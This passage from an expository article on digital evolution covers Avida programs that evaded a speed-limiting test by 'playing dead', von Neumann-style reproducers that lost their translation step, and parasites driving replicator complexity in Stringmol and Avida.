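According to Wilke and Adami, theory and simulations indicate that a single robust but slow-copying mutant can take over a population of faster programs if its descendants, as a group, would have the higher overall growth rate. The mutant's own copying speed has only a minor influence on its chances.

In 2003, no experiment had clearly shown that slower viruses displace faster ones for this reason, although RNA viruses mutate often enough for the effect to matter. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* notes that researchers later extended the Avida work in laboratory experiments with viruses that infect bacteria.

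Wilke and Adami did not know exactly what makes an Avida program robust. Idle code is not essential to robustness, because programs also became more robust when the experimenters kept genome length fixed. The programs usually lost copying speed as they gained robustness. Wilke and Adami suggested that the programs' code had evolved into a more fault-tolerant form, in some cases by adding redundancy and giving up highly optimised functions.

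## The Avida organisms that stopped copying when tested

Robustness to mutation is hard to study by itself in Avida, because programs also keep evolving new tasks. In *Selective Pressures on Genomes in Molecular Evolution*, Ofria, Adami and Collier ran 100 populations at each of three mutation rates, with genomes fixed at 100 instructions. The fraction of mutations that did no harm was higher at higher mutation rates, but it fell slowly at all three, because instructions that became part of a new task could no longer mutate without harm. To study robustness by itself, an experimenter would have to stop programs from getting faster.

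Charles Ofria's programs evolved ways around two versions of his test before a third one worked. The fullest account, in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, is a first-hand recollection that doesn't include the number of runs, measurements or genomes. The 2020 journal version adds none of these to the 2018 preprint. The paper contains 32 stories chosen from 90 submissions, which were requested on mailing lists. It describes its stories as fact-checked, but they were chosen for being surprising, so this one can't show how often such a test would fail. No later replication seems to have been published, although Avida is free to download.

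### The test

Ofria set the system to pause whenever a mutation occurred and to measure the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and kept the rest in the population. Ofria expected this to stop copying speeds from rising while still allowing programs to become more robust.

Ofria and Wilke explain that the test environment executes a program until it produces a working offspring or reaches a time limit. No general method can identify every program that will never copy itself, so the system must eventually stop the test and treat the program as dead.

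A program that doesn't copy itself in the test therefore counts as slower than any program that does. Ofria's rule deleted only faster mutants, so it kept the ones that didn't copy themselves in the test. That would normally be harmless, because a program that really can't copy itself leaves no descendants.

### Round one: the same inputs every time

Copying speeds stayed level at first, as Ofria had expected, and then began to rise. He eventually found that the test environment was giving every program the same input numbers. Some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers. In the population, where the inputs varied, they copied faster than their ancestors had.

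A program can behave like this without any concept of a test. Avida programs hold their inputs in the same registers that their comparison instructions use, so a mutation can make a step in the copying code depend on an input. If copying failed only for one particular 32-bit input, a random input would cause the failure about once in 4.3 billion times. If the failure depended on only five of the bits, it would occur once in 32 times, which would be a modest handicap.

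A mutation that caused the rarer kind of failure would make almost no difference in the population, and it would pass the test because the mutant would appear to be dead. It could then spread by chance. Any later mutation that made the program faster would pass too, provided the program still failed on the test inputs. This two-step route is only a possibility, since without the genomes nobody can check how the programs did it.

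The test made the failure advantageous. If 10,000 mutants were faster than their parents and one of them happened not to copy itself on the test inputs, the system would delete the other 9,999. The remaining mutant would copy itself faster than the rest of the population, so its descendants would spread, inheriting both the speed and the failure. Because the test removed the competitors of evasive programs, mutation did not have to produce such programs more often than before. The delay before speeds rose fits this explanation, since suitable mutants would have been rare.

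Discover (2005) published an earlier account of this round, based on an interview with Ofria. It also reports that the programs responded to the numbers in the test, but it says that they stopped processing numbers, not that they stopped copying. Both accounts use the phrase "play dead", which could describe either behaviour.

The right fix would have depended on whether the programs stopped copying altogether or only stopped performing tasks. If they stopped copying, Ofria could have deleted every mutant that failed to copy itself in the test. Deleting genuinely dead programs along with them would have done no harm, because dead programs have no effect on later generations. If the programs only stopped performing tasks, they would have kept copying at their basic speed, and this rule would have missed them.

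### Round two: random inputs

Ofria next gave the test environment the same random distribution of inputs that programs received in the population, so they could no longer recognize the test by its inputs. This helped, but copying speeds still rose because programs evolved that performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time.

An ordinary Avida program always does the same thing with the same inputs, but random inputs can make its behaviour vary. For example, a program that performs a task only when the last binary digit of an input is 1 will perform it about half the time.

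Suppose a mutant has a one-half chance of performing a task that doubles its speed, and its parent never performs the task. If the mutant performs the task during the test, the system measures the doubled speed and deletes it. Otherwise, the mutant looks no faster than its parent and survives, so its chance of passing is one half.

After passing, it still performs the task in half of its copying cycles, so its mean speed is

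½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5

times its parent's. The number of copies it makes rises by less than this, because each slow cycle lasts twice as long as a fast one. Two average cycles take 1 + ½ units of time, where the parent needs 2, so the mutant makes about 1.33 times as many copies.

If the probability is p, the chance of passing is 1 − p and the mean speed afterwards is 1 + p. If the task takes no time, the mutant makes 2/(2 − p) times as many copies as its parent in the same period.

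| Probability of performing the task | Chance of passing the test | Mean speed afterwards | Copies made while the parent makes 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 105 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 133 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 182 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 200 |

A mutant that performs the task more often gains more speed but is less likely to survive the test, and only one that performs it every time has no chance of surviving. The mutant is tested once, whereas it and all its exact copies benefit from the speed from then on. Suppose 100 mutants arise that perform the task with a probability of 0.5, and 100 with a probability of 0.9. About 50 of the first kind and 10 of the second survive the test, but the second kind multiplies faster and would make up the difference in about five of the parent's copying cycles.

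A program could also make several tasks depend on the same digit of an input. It would then perform either all of them or none in the test, so another task would speed it up in the fast cycles without reducing its chance of passing.

The mutation rate matters because every copy with a new mutation is tested again. Suppose the system still compares mutated copies with the slower speed, and a tenth of all copies are mutated. A program that performs the task half the time then loses one copy in 20 to the test, but still leaves about 127 copies for every 100 its parent leaves. If every copy had a mutation, the program would lose half of them and leave only 67.

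More generally, if the system tested every copy, the number of surviving copies relative to the parent's could not exceed

(1 + p)(1 − p) = 1 − p²,

which is below 1 for any p above zero. Occasional performance would then never pay under this rule. Ofria was interested in high mutation rates, where many copies would face a test, but the account does not give the rate he used. Since speeds did rise, either enough copies must have escaped testing or the comparison with the parent must have been more lenient than the one assumed here.

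### Round three: speeds in the population itself

Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each lineage. While the population was running, the system removed any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

In the first two rounds, a program could be slow during the test and fast afterwards. This was no longer possible, because the system now checked the same speed that determined how many copies the program made. If a program was fast in only half its cycles, the system would soon record a fast one. A program could still avoid removal by staying slow, but then it gained no advantage, as Ofria had originally intended.

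### When a filter works against selection

Randomizing the inputs is sometimes enough to close a loophole. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also describes an experiment in which Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to learn which objects were safe to eat. Food and poison always alternated, and networks evolved that followed this pattern and ignored what the objects were. The researchers fixed this by presenting the objects in random order.

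In the learning experiment, networks scored highly for eating food and avoiding poison. Once the pattern was gone, they had to learn about the objects to do this, so selection favoured what the researchers wanted. Ofria, by contrast, was trying to remove the fastest copiers from a population in which selection favoured fast copying. Random inputs blocked one way of getting past the test, but organisms that found another would still have more offspring.

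Other systems have had similar gaps between what they check and what a program does. Tierra's 72etq gained processor time by reserving twice the memory its genome needed. Programs written in the machine code of the Z80, an early microprocessor, evolved to halt only during validation. In another of the collected stories, researchers used evolution to repair faulty software and limited how much processor time a candidate program could use. Some evolved programs slept forever, which did not count towards the limit.

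Selection for evading a filter is weaker when the filter removes variants that selection would remove anyway. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013) reports an experiment in which the researchers disallowed harmful mutations in digital organisms. A mutant that got past this filter would usually have gained nothing, because it would still have reproduced more slowly than its parent. Evasion could have helped in the long term, since populations without the filter reached higher fitness by using certain harmful mutations as steps towards better programs. But a lineage could benefit only if a later mutation more than made up for the damage before the lineage died out. Ofria's evasive programs, by contrast, benefited from their extra speed as soon as they had passed the test.

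## Von Neumann-style reproducers that lost their translation step

McMullin and Hasegawa, of Dublin City University, wrote an Avida program that reproduces by von Neumann's scheme. It carries a coded description of itself, which it translates to build its offspring and also copies. Some of its descendants evolved to skip the translation and copy themselves directly, and they reproduced more than twice as fast.

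### Why a program might translate

A program in memory can reproduce by copying itself directly, without needing a description of itself. Von Neumann gave his machine a description partly because a working machine may change while another machine is copying it. But McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp point out in *Who Needs Genomes?* that the numbers in Tierra's memory don't change while they are being copied.

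They suggested another possible benefit. In a self-copier, a change to one number in the genome always has the same effect on the program, so a single mutation can produce only a fixed set of variants. A program that inherits its own translation table can also inherit an altered table, and the same mutation in the description may then have a different effect. Evolution might then reach programs that were previously many mutations away. But this advantage would take many generations to appear, while translation uses processor time in every generation.

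### A description and a lookup table

Hasegawa (2015), in *On the Evolution of Genotype-Phenotype Mapping*, gives the full listing of the Avida program. It consists of 644 words, each a number from 0 to 27 that can stand for an instruction. Half of them form the working part and half the description:

```
  0-27     prepare to translate
 28-193    translation loop
194-245    prepare to copy
246-293    copy loop
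294-321    lookup table
322-643    description of words 0-321
```

Avida's usual copying instruction moves a word directly from one place to another, so a program cannot translate it on the way. Hasegawa therefore added two instructions to the usual 26, one to read a word into the processor and one to write a word from the processor into memory.

The lookup table lists the 28 instructions in reverse order, so a 0 in the description translates into instruction 27, a 1 into instruction 26, and so on. The description also has to encode the table. Entry 5 of the offspring's table is encoded as 5, because 5 translates into whatever entry 5 of the parent's table contains. This part of the description is therefore always the numbers 0 to 27 in order, whatever the table contains. The description holds no independent record of the table, so each offspring's table comes from its parent's.

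To reproduce, the program first reserves memory for its offspring and finds the addresses of its table and description. In each round of the translation loop, it reads the next word of the description, looks up the corresponding entry in the table and writes the result into the offspring. The first word of the description is 5. Entry 5 of the table is at address 294 + 5 = 299 and contains 22, the instruction that reserves memory, so the program writes 22 at address 644, where the offspring begins.

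Each round takes 128 steps. The processor has only three registers, and the program spends most of the round moving stored numbers between two stacks to reach the ones it needs. The offspring's working part is complete after 322 rounds. The copy loop then copies the description without translating it, at 34 steps per word, and a final instruction releases the offspring. The whole process takes 52,218 steps, and translation and the preparation for it take up 41,231 of them, or 79 per cent.

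### One missing instruction

Hasegawa started 30 runs with this program in a world with room for 3,600 programs. Avida measures time in updates, and a program executes 30 instructions per update on average. Each run lasted 50,000 updates, long enough for the ancestor to reproduce about 29 times. The mutation rate was 0.0001753 per word written, so about 11 per cent of offspring contained at least one error.

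In six runs, a strain with an altered description outnumbered the ancestor. In four others, the only strains that outnumbered it had an error in the working part alone. In the other 20 runs, the ancestor remained the most common strain.

Hasegawa traced one of the six successful mutants step by step. An error had changed one word of its description from 13 to 14. In the working part, this replaced an instruction that puts a number on a stack with one that subtracts 1. Only the top number on a stack is accessible, so when one number is missing, the numbers below it are one place too high and later instructions pick up the wrong ones.

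As a result, the translation loop stops after two rounds. It writes the offspring's first word correctly and the second incorrectly. The program then moves on to its copy loop, but where it should find the address of the description, 322, it finds the number 1. It uses this number to decide where to start copying, where to put the copy and how many words to copy:

ancestor: start at 322 and copy 644 − 322 = 322 words

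mutant: start at 1 and copy 644 − 1 = 643 words.

The mutant therefore overwrites the incorrect second word and copies everything after it, including the working part and the description. It stops in the right place because the starting point and the number of words still add up to 644. The word at address 0 is already there, so the offspring is complete.

The mutant reproduces in 22,172 steps, 2.36 times as fast as the ancestor. Both are 644 words long, so the mutant's advantage comes entirely from avoiding translation. It still copies the description, although it no longer needs it.

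McMullin and Hasegawa had expected self-copiers to win if they appeared, but were surprised that a single mutation could produce one, because several parts of the process have to work together. Part of the explanation is that a von Neumann reproducer must contain a copier for its description. In Avida, the working part and the description are both strings of numbers in the same memory, so the same copier works on both, and one wrong address was enough to redirect it.

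The mutant first appeared at update 13,917 and was the most common strain by update 22,100, about 11 of its own copying cycles later. It then alternated in the lead with a strain that had an error only in its working part, and that second strain led from update 30,100 to the end. The world was less than a fifth full at update 20,000, so at first the new strains were growing faster than the ancestor but not yet competing with it for space. Hasegawa also ran a separate test without mutation, placing the ancestor and the traced mutant together in an empty world, and the mutant displaced the ancestor before update 40,000.

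He did not trace the mutants from the other five runs, but inferred that they were self-copiers too. All had mutations in the translation loop and reproduced in 22,044 to 22,174 steps. They used the copying instruction for 643 or 644 words, leaving almost none to be produced by translation, which strongly supports his inference.

Hasegawa suspected that some or all of the successful strains in the remaining four runs were also self-copiers, which would explain how they passed on an error in the working part. A self-copier copies such an error, but a von Neumann reproducer normally corrects it in the next generation because it builds the offspring's working part from the description. The 20 runs without a takeover are weak evidence that translation was stable, since they lasted only about 29 of the ancestor's reproductive cycles.

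### How common such mutations are

To find out what else a single mutation could do, Hasegawa replaced each of the 322 words of the description with each of the 27 alternatives, producing 8,694 mutants. He built the working part that matched each altered description, then ran the mutant and its descendants without further errors. He counted a mutant as viable if it or any of its descendants could start an exponentially growing population.

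| Part of the program affected | Mutants tested | Viable | Share viable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation for translating | 756 | 45 | 6% |
| Translation loop | 4,482 | 222 | 5% |
| Preparation for copying | 1,404 | 322 | 23% |
| Copy loop | 1,296 | 101 | 8% |
| Lookup table | 756 | 189 | 25% |
| Total | 8,694 | 879 | 10% |

Another 28 mutants had too many different descendants to classify. Von Neumann had remarked that a random mutation in a machine like his would most probably be lethal, and about 90 per cent of the mutations in the experiment were lethal.

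Of the 879 viable mutants, 804 were no faster than the ancestor, but 60 were more than twice as fast. Hasegawa thought it likely that the fast group included self-copiers, though he had no automatic way to check how a program reproduces. If all 60 were self-copiers, then at the mutation rate in his runs, about one reproduction in 2,600 would create a self-copier by mutating the description. A full world of 3,600 programs would then produce more than one each time the population reproduced, so a takeover would be very likely in a longer run.

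One mutant reached a similar result in an unusual way. Its mutation was in the same word as the traced mutant's but produced an extra "write" instruction. The program overwrote one entry in its lookup table and one word of its description before dividing. This left two identical programs that differed from the original. Both could reproduce, again in 22,172 steps, and Hasegawa judged that they were most likely self-copiers.

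The program's working part never uses seven of the 28 instructions. All 189 mutations that removed one of these seven from the lookup table were harmless, and all 567 that removed one of the other 21 were fatal. Mutation could therefore change the translation and leave the program viable, but only by reducing the range of instructions the program could give its offspring. It could not increase that range, because the original table already contained every instruction.

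McMullin and Hasegawa stressed that Avida's designers had made self-copying extremely easy, since a program needs only 15 instructions to do it. They regarded the loss of translation as essentially irreversible under these conditions. They planned to add mechanisms that would favour programs with a translation step, to study how translation itself evolved.

### Programs that build only defective offspring

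Von Neumann's scheme also delays the effects of copying errors. If a self-copier miscopies an instruction, its offspring's program is faulty immediately. A von Neumann reproducer that miscopies a word of the description still gives its offspring sound working parts, because it builds them from its own intact description. The error first shows up in the working parts of the grandchildren, which the offspring builds from the faulty copy.

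A program with a fatal error in its description can therefore still work and build offspring, but none of them can reproduce. Given the mutation rate and the share of mutations that were fatal, about 5 per cent of all offspring in Hasegawa's runs would have had such an error. He uses the term "pathological constructor" for a program that remains unchanged while producing sterile offspring. Its offspring increase only linearly because they can't build anything themselves, while working reproducers can multiply exponentially. He therefore expected pathological constructors to have little effect in the long run.

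Baugh and Mc Mullin (2013), in *The Emergence of Pathological Constructors when Implementing the Von Neumann Architecture*, report that pathological constructors quickly and consistently appeared in Tierra among the descendants of a von Neumann reproducer they had designed. These programs rapidly built short, defective offspring that could not reproduce but still occupied memory and used processor time. When several constructors were active at once, their offspring displaced every functional program and the population collapsed.

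The shortness of the offspring probably made the problem worse. Offspring that lack a section of the program take less time to build, so a constructor can produce several while a functional program builds one. Hasegawa's Avida runs had no mutations that inserted or deleted words, which may have made rapid production of short offspring less likely. Delayed expression would also help constructors to arise in Tierra, because a program with a damaged description could still work properly.

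Unlike Ray's parasites, pathological constructors have their own working machinery, so they can keep producing defective offspring however few functional programs are left. Parasites need hosts, and their numbers fall when hosts become scarce.

### Translation that lasted

Neither collapse nor the loss of translation was inevitable in Tierra. In *Evolution of Genotype-Phenotype mapping in a von Neumann Self-reproduction*, Baugh and Mc Mullin ran a von Neumann reproducer for 100 billion instructions, or about 250,000 generations. Its language had 64 symbols, and the ancestor used 28 of them as instructions for reproducing. The original lookup table translated each symbol into itself.

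Parasites evolved, much as they had in Ray's experiments. The lookup tables also changed, and all 36 unused symbols eventually disappeared from them. Suppose symbol 50 is unused, and an error changes the word of the description that encodes entry 50 of the table from 50 to 7. The program then looks up 7 and writes a 7 into entry 50 of its offspring's table. If a later error changes the word back to 50, the program looks up entry 50, finds the 7, and writes a 7 into the offspring's table again. Symbol 50 can return only if an error writes it directly into a table.

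Baugh and Mc Mullin compared this to Muller's ratchet, the irreversible build-up of harmful mutations in populations that reproduce without sex. The loss doesn't require selection for smaller tables, because unused symbols can disappear much more easily than they can return. Symbols that the program needs remain, because losing one is fatal. The descendants still reproduce normally and can still translate, but unlike the original design, they can no longer translate anything into the lost symbols.

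The pattern is also good evidence that the programs were still translating. In a self-copier, the table would have no function, and copying errors would keep adding unused symbols to it at random, so the tables would not end up with only the 28 useful ones.

Translation therefore lasted far longer in these Tierra runs than in the Avida runs where self-copiers took over, and Baugh and Mc Mullin describe no reward for keeping it. The two ancestors had different designs, instruction sets and worlds, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered.

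Baugh and Mc Mullin suggested that the changed tables might eventually make the programs more robust. If several symbols translate into the same common instruction, an error that replaces one of them with another has no effect. They had not yet tested whether selection favours such arrangements.

An earlier experiment in Tierra also produced altered translation tables that programs passed on reliably. McMullin and colleagues gave a distant descendant's description to the original working part, which could not rebuild the descendant, so the same description produced different programs depending on which table translated it. This result is a counterexample to Von Neumann's belief that a mutation in the constructor would always leave the offspring sterile. However, McMullin and colleagues did not expect these particular changes to open up important new routes for evolution, because their translation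 scheme was so simple.

### Whether ordinary programs translate too

How much the Avida self-copiers had lost depends on what counts as translation. McMullin and colleagues class ordinary Tierran programs as template reproducers, like an RNA strand that serves as the pattern for its own copy. Such a program inspects and copies its own code, and has no separate description to translate.

One can also argue that Tierran programs reproduce genetically, with the numbers in memory as the description and the running program as the machine they describe. The copy loop duplicates the numbers without interpreting them, and the processor interprets them when it executes them. Von Neumann's scheme uses a description in the same two ways. However, the processor belongs to the virtual computer, so a program neither builds it nor passes it on. Much of the machinery of reproduction is part of the Tierran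 operating system, which blurs the distinction between copying and genetic reproduction.

Hasegawa accepts that a self-copier's code serves as both program and data, but thinks the decisive difference is whether the translation can mutate. No mutation in an ordinary Tierra or Avida program can change which instruction a number stands for. If the processor's work counts as translation, the Avida self-copiers lost only the translation step they could inherit and alter, and kept the fixed one that Avida provides to every program.

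## Parasites that made replicators more complex

In two sets of experiments, replicators evolved extra copying steps or harder computations because parasites made the additional work worthwhile. The von Neumann reproducers in Avida, by contrast, became simpler and faster by dropping their translation step.

### Programs that copy one another

Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, used Stringmol, a system whose programs behave somewhat like molecules. Each program is a string of symbols. Seven of the 33 symbols are instructions that move pointers, copy symbols, repeat a loop or cut a string. The other 26 are the letters A to Z, which do nothing when executed and serve mainly to bind strings together. Each letter matches the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so A binds to N and B to O. The better two stretches match,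 the more likely the strings are to bind. The position of the matching stretches determines which string runs, and that string starts running just after its own matching stretch.

The hand-written ancestor, R, has 65 symbols. It copies whatever string has bound to it, here called C:

```
R + C        the two strings bind
R + CC       R copies C, symbol by symbol, onto the end of C
R + C + C    R cuts off the copy
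```

R can't copy itself, so it reproduces only when another replicator copies it. Copying errors change, add or remove single symbols. Strings also decay at random, so a type of string lasts only if other strings keep copying it.

A parasite is a string that a replicator copies but that does not copy the replicator in return. It needs only the section that binds to the replicator and can lose the rest of its program, which makes it quicker to copy. In one example, the ancestral replicator took 230 steps to copy another of its kind and 188 to copy a parasite.

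### Why parasites destroy a mixed population

Early Stringmol experiments let any string meet any other, and parasites soon drove the whole population extinct. *On the Origin of DNA Genomes* describes the same danger for models of RNA-like replicators. A simple model shows how it happens. Let R and P be the shares of the available places that replicators and parasites occupy, F the share that is free, and m the rate of decay. Every new string needs a replicator to do the copying and a free place to go:

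dR/dt = aR²F − mR

dP/dt = bRPF − mP.

Replicators copy parasites faster than they copy each other, so b is greater than a. The ratio P/R therefore grows at the rate (b − a)RF, which is positive as long as any copying goes on. Eventually too few replicators remain to make up for decay, and both kinds die out. Tierra's hosts were safer because each could copy itself even when hosts were rare, whereas a Stringmol replicator needs another one to copy it and has trouble finding one when replicators are rare.

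Hickinbotham and colleagues put the strings on a grid of 12,500 cells, each holding at most one string. A string could bind only to one of its eight neighbours, and the copy went into an empty cell nearby or was lost. Parasites still took over small areas. Copying then stopped there, the strings decayed, and the cells emptied. Elsewhere, replicators with few parasites beside them spread into empty cells. This produced moving waves, with replicators at the front and parasites at the back. Local contact protects the population because parasites that have used up the replicators around them can't reach any others.

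In *Multilevel Selection in Models of Prebiotic Evolution II*, Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2009) regarded such waves as units that compete with one another. They compared the waves with compartments that enclose groups of replicators, as a cell membrane does, and found that either could keep a population stable.

Populations could still die out when replicators were spread across space. Hickinbotham and colleagues ran the system 20 times for up to two million time steps, starting with 100 ancestors each time, and 12 of the populations died out. The researchers blame fast-copying parasites that appeared almost immediately, before the waves had formed.

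### Slower copying and a test for partners

In seven of the eight surviving runs, the strings became shorter at first, but reactions did not become correspondingly faster. In the second half of most runs, both string length and reaction time increased. Populations still generally grew.

To find out why, Hickinbotham and colleagues followed one run instruction by instruction. The table shows how many steps a typical replicator spent on a partner of its own kind and on a parasite.

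| Time step | Steps with its own kind | Steps with a parasite | Parasite copied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 230 | 188 | yes |
| 600,000 | 183 | 129 | yes |
| 680,000 | 262 | 218 | no |
| 1,500,000 | 224 | 191 | no |

By step 600,000 the replicators were shorter but had also begun to "self-scan". Before copying its partner, a replicator copied each of its own symbols over itself, which normally changed nothing. The scan took the same time whatever the partner's length, so it reduced the advantage of being short. At that point a replicator took 183 steps to copy its own kind and 129 to copy a parasite, so it copied parasites 42 per cent faster. If 50 of the steps in each reaction were scanning, the times without them would be 133 and 79, and the parasite's advantage would be 68 per cent.

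The measured advantage of 42 per cent is larger than the 22 per cent at the beginning of the run, but the parasites in the two examples were different, so the timings alone don't prove that scanning helped. A growth test gives better evidence that slower copiers could win. Hickinbotham and colleagues let common replicators multiply without mutation, starting from two of each. Among those present at step 680,000, one group grew faster than the ancestor, and another grew more slowly but had protection against parasites. The slower group was dominant by step 1,080,000.

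Slow copying probably depended on space in another way. A string's neighbours copy it at a speed set by their own programs, so it gains little if it alone copies slowly. It benefits if its neighbours are similar and also hold back parasites, which is more likely when offspring stay close to their parents.

Scanning also roughly doubled the mutation rate per reaction, because the replicator now copied its own symbols as well as its partner's, with the same risk of error. New types appeared more often after scanning evolved. No experiment separated the effect of the extra mutations from that of the delay, so the mutations may have been only a side effect.

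The way the replicators bound to each other also changed. The ancestor bound through two different stretches that matched each other, so a parasite with only one of them could bind to replicators but not to other parasites. In the evolved replicators, the binding stretch matched itself, so parasites that could bind to replicators also bound to one another and wasted time.

By step 680,000, some replicators could check whether another string was of their own kind. Partway through the reaction, the program switched to executing the partner's code. A partner of the same kind contained an instruction that switched execution back, and copying could begin. A parasite without that instruction was not copied, and the reaction occupied it for 218 steps.

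The check tests for one piece of code, so any string with that piece can pass. New parasites soon passed because they arose from replicators. A replicator that lost its copying code but kept the switching instruction became a parasite. Further checks followed, and by step 1,500,000 a parasite needed so much code to pass them that it was hardly shorter than a replicator. At that point, only 323 of 5,671 reactions, about 6 per cent, were parasitic.

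When parasites were rare, selection again favoured efficient copying, and simpler replicators replaced those with elaborate checks. New parasites then spread. One of them damaged replicators through a misplaced cut, in a reaction that removed the end of the replicator and attached it to a copy of the parasite. The shortened replicator could no longer copy its own kind but could still copy the parasite.

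Misplaced cuts also helped to create new defences. A mutation in one symbol could change where copying or cutting began, so the next reactions produced truncated or joined strings. Most of these strings could not sustain themselves, but a series of such accidents produced the first self-scanning replicator. Large rearrangements therefore arose even though Hickinbotham and colleagues had programmed only single-symbol errors.

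Self-scanning, the change in binding, and detours through the partner's code evolved in every run analysed, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the detailed history comes from a single run, and there were no parasite-free runs for comparison.

### Avida hosts that had to keep changing

Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, did make that comparison. They used Avida's nine logic tasks but dropped the larger rewards for harder ones. A host had to perform at least one of the nine to obtain the resource it needed to reproduce. The ancestor could perform only NOT, one of the two simplest tasks.

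The parasites were separate programs that the experimenters introduced early in each run. A parasite could infect a host if the two performed at least one task in common, even if their code for it was completely different. The parasite then took 80 per cent of the host's processor time and used it to copy itself. A host that performed only NOT was open to any parasite that performed NOT, but could escape by switching to a task the parasite did not perform. An infected host kept only a fifth of its processor time, so an uninfected one would reproduce faster even if its new task made each copy take four times as many steps.

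Zaman and colleagues ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without, and measured complexity by the number of "nand" operations that a host's hardest task requires. Complexity rose faster and much further with parasites. EQU, the hardest task, evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the others. Complexity also rose a little in the parasite-free populations, because they started with the simplest possible task and random change could only make them more complex.

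The first new task to evolve was nearly always NAND, which is no harder than NOT, so hosts and parasites could have gone back and forth between two simple tasks forever. Zaman and colleagues attribute the continued rise in complexity to a kind of memory in the parasite population. Parasites often performed four or five tasks, so they could still infect types of host that had become rare. Most hosts performed only one task, because each additional one exposed them to more parasites. Because parasites already performed the simple tasks, a host usually had to evolve a harder one to escape.

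Several other experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers chose a single resistant host, then a single parasite that could infect it, and repeated the cycle 50 times. This removed the variety of parasites that preserved the memory, and the hosts ended up no more complex than those that had never met a parasite. In others, the researchers kept the mixture of parasites fixed or replayed how it had changed in an earlier run, so the parasites could not respond to the hosts. These hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than they did when hosts and parasites could both evolve.

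The gains depended on continued infection. When the researchers removed the parasites halfway through a run, the hosts finished with much simpler tasks than hosts that kept their parasites, but more complex ones than hosts that had never had any. Populations that started with EQU simplified even with parasites present, because the hosts could at first escape the parasites by switching to easy tasks. Their complexity levelled off well above that of the parasite-free populations.

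Parasites also affected how readily hosts could switch tasks. Zaman and colleagues took the most common host from each population and tested every possible change of one instruction. Mutations that replaced one task with another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. The difference remained significant between hosts that performed the same tasks, so harder tasks alone didn't explain it. A lineage that could switch tasks with a single mutation was more likely to survive the next parasite, and its descendants inherited code that made switching easy.

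### Space, matching rules and later tests

Stringmol replicators improved their protection against parasites by changing the copying process, whereas Avida hosts changed a computation separate from copying. In Stringmol, deleting part of a replicator can create a parasite, but *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* notes that free-living Avida programs cannot evolve into parasites.

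In Zaman and colleagues' Avida experiments, hosts and parasites lived in a well-mixed population. The hosts did not need spatial structure to avoid the collapse that threatens Stringmol, because they copy themselves and can reproduce without meeting another host. The parasites died out in 12 of the 50 runs.

The Avida result depended instead on the matching rule and the available tasks. Seven of the nine tasks are harder than NOT, so hosts that kept changing tasks were bound to try harder ones. Acosta and Zaman (2022), in *Ecological Opportunity and Necessity*, varied the number of tasks from 4 to 20. Hosts that evolved with parasites performed more complex tasks on average, and their complexity rose with the number of available tasks. Parasites increased the variety of tasks among hosts when there was one resource, had no effect on it with four, and reduced it with ten or twenty.

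Johnson, Mendoza and colleagues (2026), in *Saved by the Symbiont*, found a similar effect in different software. Their hosts also lived in a well-mixed population and earned the same amount for every task. A "stress event" occurred at regular intervals and could kill a host if its parasite performed the same task. When these events were frequent and carried a 50 or 100 per cent risk of death, hosts evolved the hardest tasks significantly more often than when matching parasites were harmless. In control runs where similar numbers of hosts died at random, none of the three hardest tasks evolved. Rare events with a 50 per cent risk had no significant effect.

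Johnson and colleagues also tested a partner that protected hosts sharing its task instead of harming them. Harder tasks brought greater rewards, but under frequent stress hosts evolved them less often, because changing task meant losing protection. Thus, although matching favours complexity when it harms the host, it can hold complexity back when it helps.

*How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life* (Seoane and Solé, 2019) reports a related result from a much simpler model. Parasites tried to predict their hosts, and the hosts became computationally more complex to escape them, even though complexity carried a penalty. Together with Johnson and colleagues' experiments, this makes it unlikely that the effect is limited to Avida.

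No repeat of the 2021 Stringmol runs seems to have been published. Other work on spatially distributed replicators has also found that parasites can promote evolution, but not always towards slower copying. In Colizzi and Hogeweg's 2016 model, described in *Parasites Sustain and Enhance RNA-Like Replicators through Spatial Self-Organisation*, strong parasites indirectly led replicators to evolve higher replication rates. When each copy took longer to make, the parasites became weaker.

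Laboratory experiments with RNA provide a partial parallel. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* reports that a single type of replicating RNA gave rise to several types of host and parasite. The hosts kept evolving and branching, whereas in an earlier experiment, where they rarely encountered parasites, their evolution soon slowed. Hickinbotham and colleagues point out that some of the RNA parasites arose afresh from hosts, as the parasites in their own system did, but that another parasite lineage persisted and evolved throughout the experiment.

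Space may also have contributed to Stringmol's complexity independently of parasites. In *Tapes Together Strong*, machine-code programs could steal energy from a partner, with a fifth of it lost in the transfer. Stealing stayed limited even when programs were paired at random, partly because a program that stole heavily could use up the energy it needed to finish copying itself. Yet programs that met only their neighbours evolved more complex copying code than randomly paired ones. A Stringmol grid without parasites would show how much complexity evolves from local contact alone, but the experimenters would have to keep removing parasites because mutation constantly produces new ones.

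## Copying programs that arise from random code

In almost every experiment so far, researchers wrote the first replicator. The loops that formed from randomly placed cells are an exception, but the researchers had tuned the rules for loops. Others have filled a computer's memory with random code, without adding a handwritten ancestor, and waited for self-copying programs to appear.

Any random program has a small chance of being a replicator. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) reports a search through 3 billion random Avida sequences that found 170 self-replicators, or about one in 18 million. Most, but not all, could evolve further. The search tested each sequence on its own. In a soup, programs can also rewrite one another before any can reproduce. A group at Google that studies such soups has changed its view of how much this helps.

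### Amoeba

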